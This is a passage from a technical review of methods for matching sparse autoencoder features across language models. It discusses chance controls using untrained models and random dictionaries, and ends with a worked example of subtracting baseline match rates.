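Some researchers avoid the matching problem by training one dictionary on several models. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) describes a single SAE that takes the activations of any one model and is trained to reconstruct those of several. Crosscoders are a related design in which each dictionary entry has one activation but a separate decoder direction for every model. The shared fraction can then be computed by counting the entries that several models use, with no search for partners, but it depends partly on the training objective. If only a limited number of entries may be active on each token, an entry that helps to reconstruct two models' activations is more useful than one that helps with a single model's, so training favours shared entries. This bias is stronger in a universal SAE, because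 a feature that exists in only one model doesn't help to reconstruct the others. The drop in correlation when Ognev and colleagues removed the term that rewards reconstruction across models shows that the effect can be large. To find the chance level, one could train the same kind of dictionary after swapping the documents of one model, so that the two sets of activations come from different texts. Any entries that still appear shared would come from the objective and not from the models.

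## Controls with untrained models and random dictionaries

Two models can have a match rate above the input-permutation null without having learned anything, because both receive the same tokens. Even with random weights, each model maps the word "the" to its own fixed vector wherever the word occurs, and some trace of that vector remains in later layers. SAEs trained on the two models can each learn a feature for "the", and these features correlate at almost 1 because they fire at the same positions.

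One can find out how many matches are of this kind by running the same matching on untrained models, with new SAEs trained on their activations, and subtracting the resulting match rate. The result depends on how much of the training the control removes. A language model first converts each token to a vector, called its embedding, and training places the embeddings of related words close together. If the control model keeps the trained embeddings, its match rate still reflects some learning, and the corrected rate only measures what training added in the layers above.

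It also matters whether one or both models are untrained. If only model B is untrained, the control measures how many of the trained model A's features still have a counterpart in B. Each feature in A then has a score against the trained B and a score against the untrained B, and the first minus the second is an excess like the one Gurnee and colleagues calculated for neurons. If both models are untrained, the control measures the match rate that the whole procedure produces without any learning. A's features are then different from those of the trained A, so this rate can't be subtracted feature by feature. It can even be higher than the trained rate, as Brown and colleagues found for most of their image networks.

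### Shuffled weights in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues made an untrained model by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix of model A, one of the two one-layer models whose features matched at a median of 0.72. The shuffled model has the same weight values as A, so any difference between the two models comes from how training arranged those values.

The copy's SAE had many single-token features, for tokens such as "span", "file" and "nature". It also had features that fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code or LaTeX typesetting, and Bricken and colleagues could not find an interpretation of these that made much sense. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens does.

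Without a match rate for the copy, nobody knows how much of the 0.72 an untrained model would reproduce. That depends mainly on how many of A's features respond to a token wherever it occurs. Many features respond to a token only in certain contexts, and one of the study's dictionaries has over a hundred that respond mainly to "the". If such a feature fires on a share q of a token's occurrences, its correlation with a feature that fires on all of them is about √q, assuming that the token is fairly rare and both features fire with constant strength. A feature that fires on 1% of the occurrences would correlate at only 0.1 with a feature in an untrained model that fires on all of them, and it would have to fire on about half to reach 0.7.

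Bricken and colleagues also point out that SAE training uses no information about what the model does with a feature in later steps. Any sensible effect a feature has on the model's predictions must therefore come from the model, not from correlations in the text. This makes a match in both activations and effects harder to attribute to shared text than a match in activations alone.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

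In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with larger models. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 100 million tokens for each SAE. They compared five versions of each model.

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
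| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained embeddings | Random, as above |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Noise control | A new random vector at every occurrence of a token | Trained |

The main measure was an automated interpretability score. For each of 100 features per SAE, the language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description based on text where the feature fires. The same model then used the description to judge whether the feature fires on marked tokens in other text. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

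In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlap, while the noise control scores close to chance. The random versions of the smaller models score relatively low, which may be why Bricken and colleagues saw a clear difference in a one-layer model. Measures of SAE reconstruction quality are also similar for trained and random versions. Lan and colleagues, who trained SAEs in nearly the same way on Pythia-70M, report an average explained variance of 0.75 for the trained model and 0.71 for a randomised one.

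Most of the interpretability score seems to depend on token identity. The score holds up in the random versions, which lose the trained weights but keep a consistent vector for each token, but it falls sharply in the noise control, which keeps the weights and loses the consistent vectors. These results don't show that the trained weights add nothing, because a trained model that receives noise also can't do its normal computation.

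Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many distinct tokens a feature responds to. They took the examples that activate each feature most strongly and calculated

entropy = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t),

where p(t) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, the average entropy rises from early to late layers. In the random versions it is generally lower and doesn't rise with depth.

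An untrained model would probably reproduce many matches in early layers and fewer in late ones, so the correction for chance should shrink with depth. A single corrected rate for a whole model would hide this change. Reporting match rates separately for low-entropy and high-entropy features would be more informative.

The re-randomised versions resemble the trained model more closely than the step-0 version does, probably because they keep the overall size of the trained weights. A comparison with step 0 alone might therefore understate what random weights can reproduce.

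Heap and colleagues claim that good average scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found learned computation. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones, and they did not match features between models. They tested one family of models on one text collection and used one model to write the descriptions. They cite an earlier study of chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones, and suggest that language is different because its concepts already occur sparsely in the text.

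### Why random weights can preserve matches

Heap and colleagues explain with a simple model how features could survive random weights. Suppose an activation vector is x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of all features, most of them zero, and the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions change from D to WD, but the strengths z stay the same. A second model with a different random matrix V would produce (VD)z. If the SAEs recovered z from both models, every feature would have a match with an activation correlation of 1, although the decoder directions would be unrelated. Activation correlation, the usual measure for comparing different models, can therefore be perfect even when both matrices are random.

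Real networks also apply non-linear functions. In experiments on artificial data, Heap and colleagues found that a random two-layer network's responses were fairly easy to describe with few features, even when the input was Gaussian noise. Random weights may therefore create sparse structure as well as preserve it, but they did not determine which effect dominates in transformers. The difference affects match rates because two random models can share structure that they preserve from the text, whereas structure created by their own random weights would differ and produce few matches.

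### A trained Pythia against a randomised one

Of the feature comparisons in the previous sections, only Lan and colleagues' includes an untrained language model as a control. They trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia-70M and on a copy with random weights, then ran their usual matching and filtering on 40,000 tokens. On average, about 1% of the feature pairs passed the filters. SVCCA and RSA scores were very low, even between the same layers of the two models. Lan and colleagues conclude that the similarity they found between trained models reflects the models' computation and not just the sparsity of text.

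The 1% control rate is best compared with the 2% to 4% of pairs that survived with equally short-trained SAEs on normal models. It is a quarter to a half of that rate, and subtracting it leaves 1 to 3 percentage points. With publicly available SAEs, which had far more training, 20% to 30% of pairs usually survive. Most of the drop from that range to 1% therefore comes from the short SAE training rather than the random weights.

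Some of the surviving pairs may be coincidences. With 32 active features per token, the average feature fires about 39 times in 40,000 tokens. If firing rates vary as much as in the earlier calculation for Pythia, between a handful and about 300 pairs would match perfectly because both features fire only once, on the same token. For comparison, the 1% is about 330 pairs. Such coincidences also inflate the 2% to 4%, so subtracting the control rate removes them along with the matches that come from text.

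The randomised copy kept the trained embeddings, which makes the low scores more convincing. Both models started from identical token vectors, with related words already close together, yet the arrangements of their features had little in common. The result shows that a trained model's feature space differs from a random one's, but because only one of the models was random, it doesn't show how similar two random models would be.

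Randomising both models, each with its own random weights, would fill that gap. With the trained embeddings kept, both SAEs might learn mostly single-token features and place related tokens close together. SVCCA could then be high even though neither model had learned anything in the layers above its embeddings. The result should be compared with the average SVCCA of 0.376 between SAEs trained on Pythia-70M from two seeds. If two random copies scored 0.35, the text and the embeddings could account for most of that similarity, whereas a score of 0.05 would make the conclusion of Lan and colleagues much stronger. A third version with random embeddings would show how much the embeddings contribute to any similarity.

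### Random dictionaries on a trained model

Another control keeps the trained model but randomises the SAE, as in the comparison of Pythia with Mamba. This tests whether learning the dictionary matters, whereas a control with an untrained model tests whether training the language model does.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares fully trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with three partly random versions. The first has fixed random decoder directions. The second has fixed random encoder directions, so training can only adjust the decoder and how easily each feature fires. In the third, called soft-frozen, each decoder direction starts at random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The table gives the results at layer 12 for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features, of which about 160 are active per token.

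| SAE | Variance explained | Concept detection | Targeted editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Concept detection measures how accurately a single feature identifies a property of the text, such as topic or sentiment, and guessing would score 0.5. Targeted editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country a city is in, without altering others. The soft-frozen version also has an automated interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE.

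Across three layers of two models, the trained SAE explained significantly more variance than the random baselines in all 30 comparisons, and it was significantly better in 21 of 30 for concept detection and 20 of 30 for editing. The claim that random baselines match trained SAEs is therefore too strong. It also relies on choosing the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline is best on all of them. However, the gaps in detection and editing are often small, so a good score on either is weak evidence that an SAE has learned meaningful directions.

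Directions in the study's soft-frozen SAEs can hardly match across seeds, although the study does not itself match features between SAEs. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so even the closest of 73,728 random starting directions has a cosine of only about 0.10 with any given feature. Moving that direction as far toward the feature as the constraint allows raises the cosine to about 0.68. If two SAEs with different seeds both did this for the same feature, and their remaining errors were unrelated, the cosine between their two directions would be about 0.68², or 0.46, well below the usual threshold of 0.7.

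Trained SAEs have much higher match rates, 30% for Llama and about 75% for GPT-2. These rates would be very hard to explain if all directions had stayed so close to their random starting points. The models and SAE types differ, so training soft-frozen SAEs from several seeds would be a useful direct test. But the calculation suggests that match rates across seeds can detect learning that the standard scores miss.

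That advantage disappears if the SAEs share their starting weights. If two directions each keep a cosine of 0.8 with the same starting direction but otherwise move independently, their cosine with each other is about 0.64. A match rate computed with a cosine threshold near 0.64 would then be weak evidence of shared learning.

### Recovering known features

The same study trained SAEs on artificial data, where the true features are known. It created 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each data point from about 20 of them on average. Some features occurred far more often than others, as in real models. The SAEs matched the data in number of features and level of sparsity. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (a type that learns nested dictionaries) recovered only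 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

Chance can't explain even the low rates. The closest of 3,200 random directions to a given feature in 100 dimensions has an expected cosine of at most about 0.40 with it, while the study describes recovery in terms of a cosine above 0.8.

These recovery rates can't be converted into match rates, or vice versa. Two SAEs could each recover the same true feature with a cosine of 0.8, but if their errors were unrelated, the two learned features would have a cosine of only 0.64 with each other and fail to match at a threshold of 0.7. Two SAEs could also match on directions that aren't true features.

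The two measures can rank SAE types differently. TopK recovered far more true features than JumpReLU on the artificial data, but in the 96-run study of GPT-2, JumpReLU features recurred more reliably at the same explained variance. The artificial features occur independently of each other, unlike those in language, so the ranking might change with more realistic data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also reports that partly random TopK SAEs are competitive with trained ones on real activations, so TopK's advantage may not hold there.

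### A worked subtraction

In an example with invented numbers, model A has 10,000 SAE features, and a feature counts as matched if its highest activation correlation with any feature of the other model is at least 0.7. A researcher matches A's features to those of a trained model B, then to those of an untrained copy of B with its own SAE.

| Features in A | Number | Matched in trained B | Matched in untrained B |
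|---|---|---|---|
| Fire on a single token | 3,000 | 2,700 | 1,650 |
| All others | 7,000 | 1,800 | 150 |
| Total | 10,000 | 4,500 (45%) | 1,800 (18%) |

Subtracting the 18% control rate from 45% leaves 27%. The same correction lowers the rate from 90% to 35% for single-token features, but only from 26% to 24% for the others, so nearly all of the others' matches require a trained B.

Because both comparisons use the same features from A, the researcher can also directly count the features that match only when B is trained. Suppose 1,700 of the 1,800 features with a match in the untrained B also have one in the trained B. Then 4,500 − 1,700 = 2,800 features, or 28%, match only when B is trained. Subtracting the two match rates gives 27% because it also subtracts the 100 features that match only in the untrained B.

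The first section's formula for truly matched units, which would give (45 − 18)/(100 − 18), or 33%, doesn't fit here because it assumes that matches under the null fall at random among units without a true counterpart. In this example, the features that match in the untrained B are mostly single-token features that also match in the trained B. The 28% may still be too low as an estimate of learned matches, since two trained models could have learned something in common about a token that an untrained model also tracks. Comparing correlations can help detect this. A feature that correlates at 0.98 with its match in the trained B and at 0.72 with its match in the untrained B has gained something from training, even though it passes the threshold both times.

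Suppose the researcher also swaps the trained B's documents and finds that 1% of A's features still match. The researcher shouldn't subtract this 1% as well, because the 18% already includes similar coincidences.

Finally, the researcher matches an untrained A to an untrained B, each with its own random weights, and finds that 52% of features match. Subtracting this from 45% gives −7%, which can't be a share of features. Because the untrained models match at such a high rate, the 45% alone is not evidence that training produced the matches, but it is still true that 2,800 features in A match only when B is trained. The 52% is probably so high because the untrained dictionaries consist mostly of single-token features, which match easily, while 70% of the features in the trained A are of other kinds.
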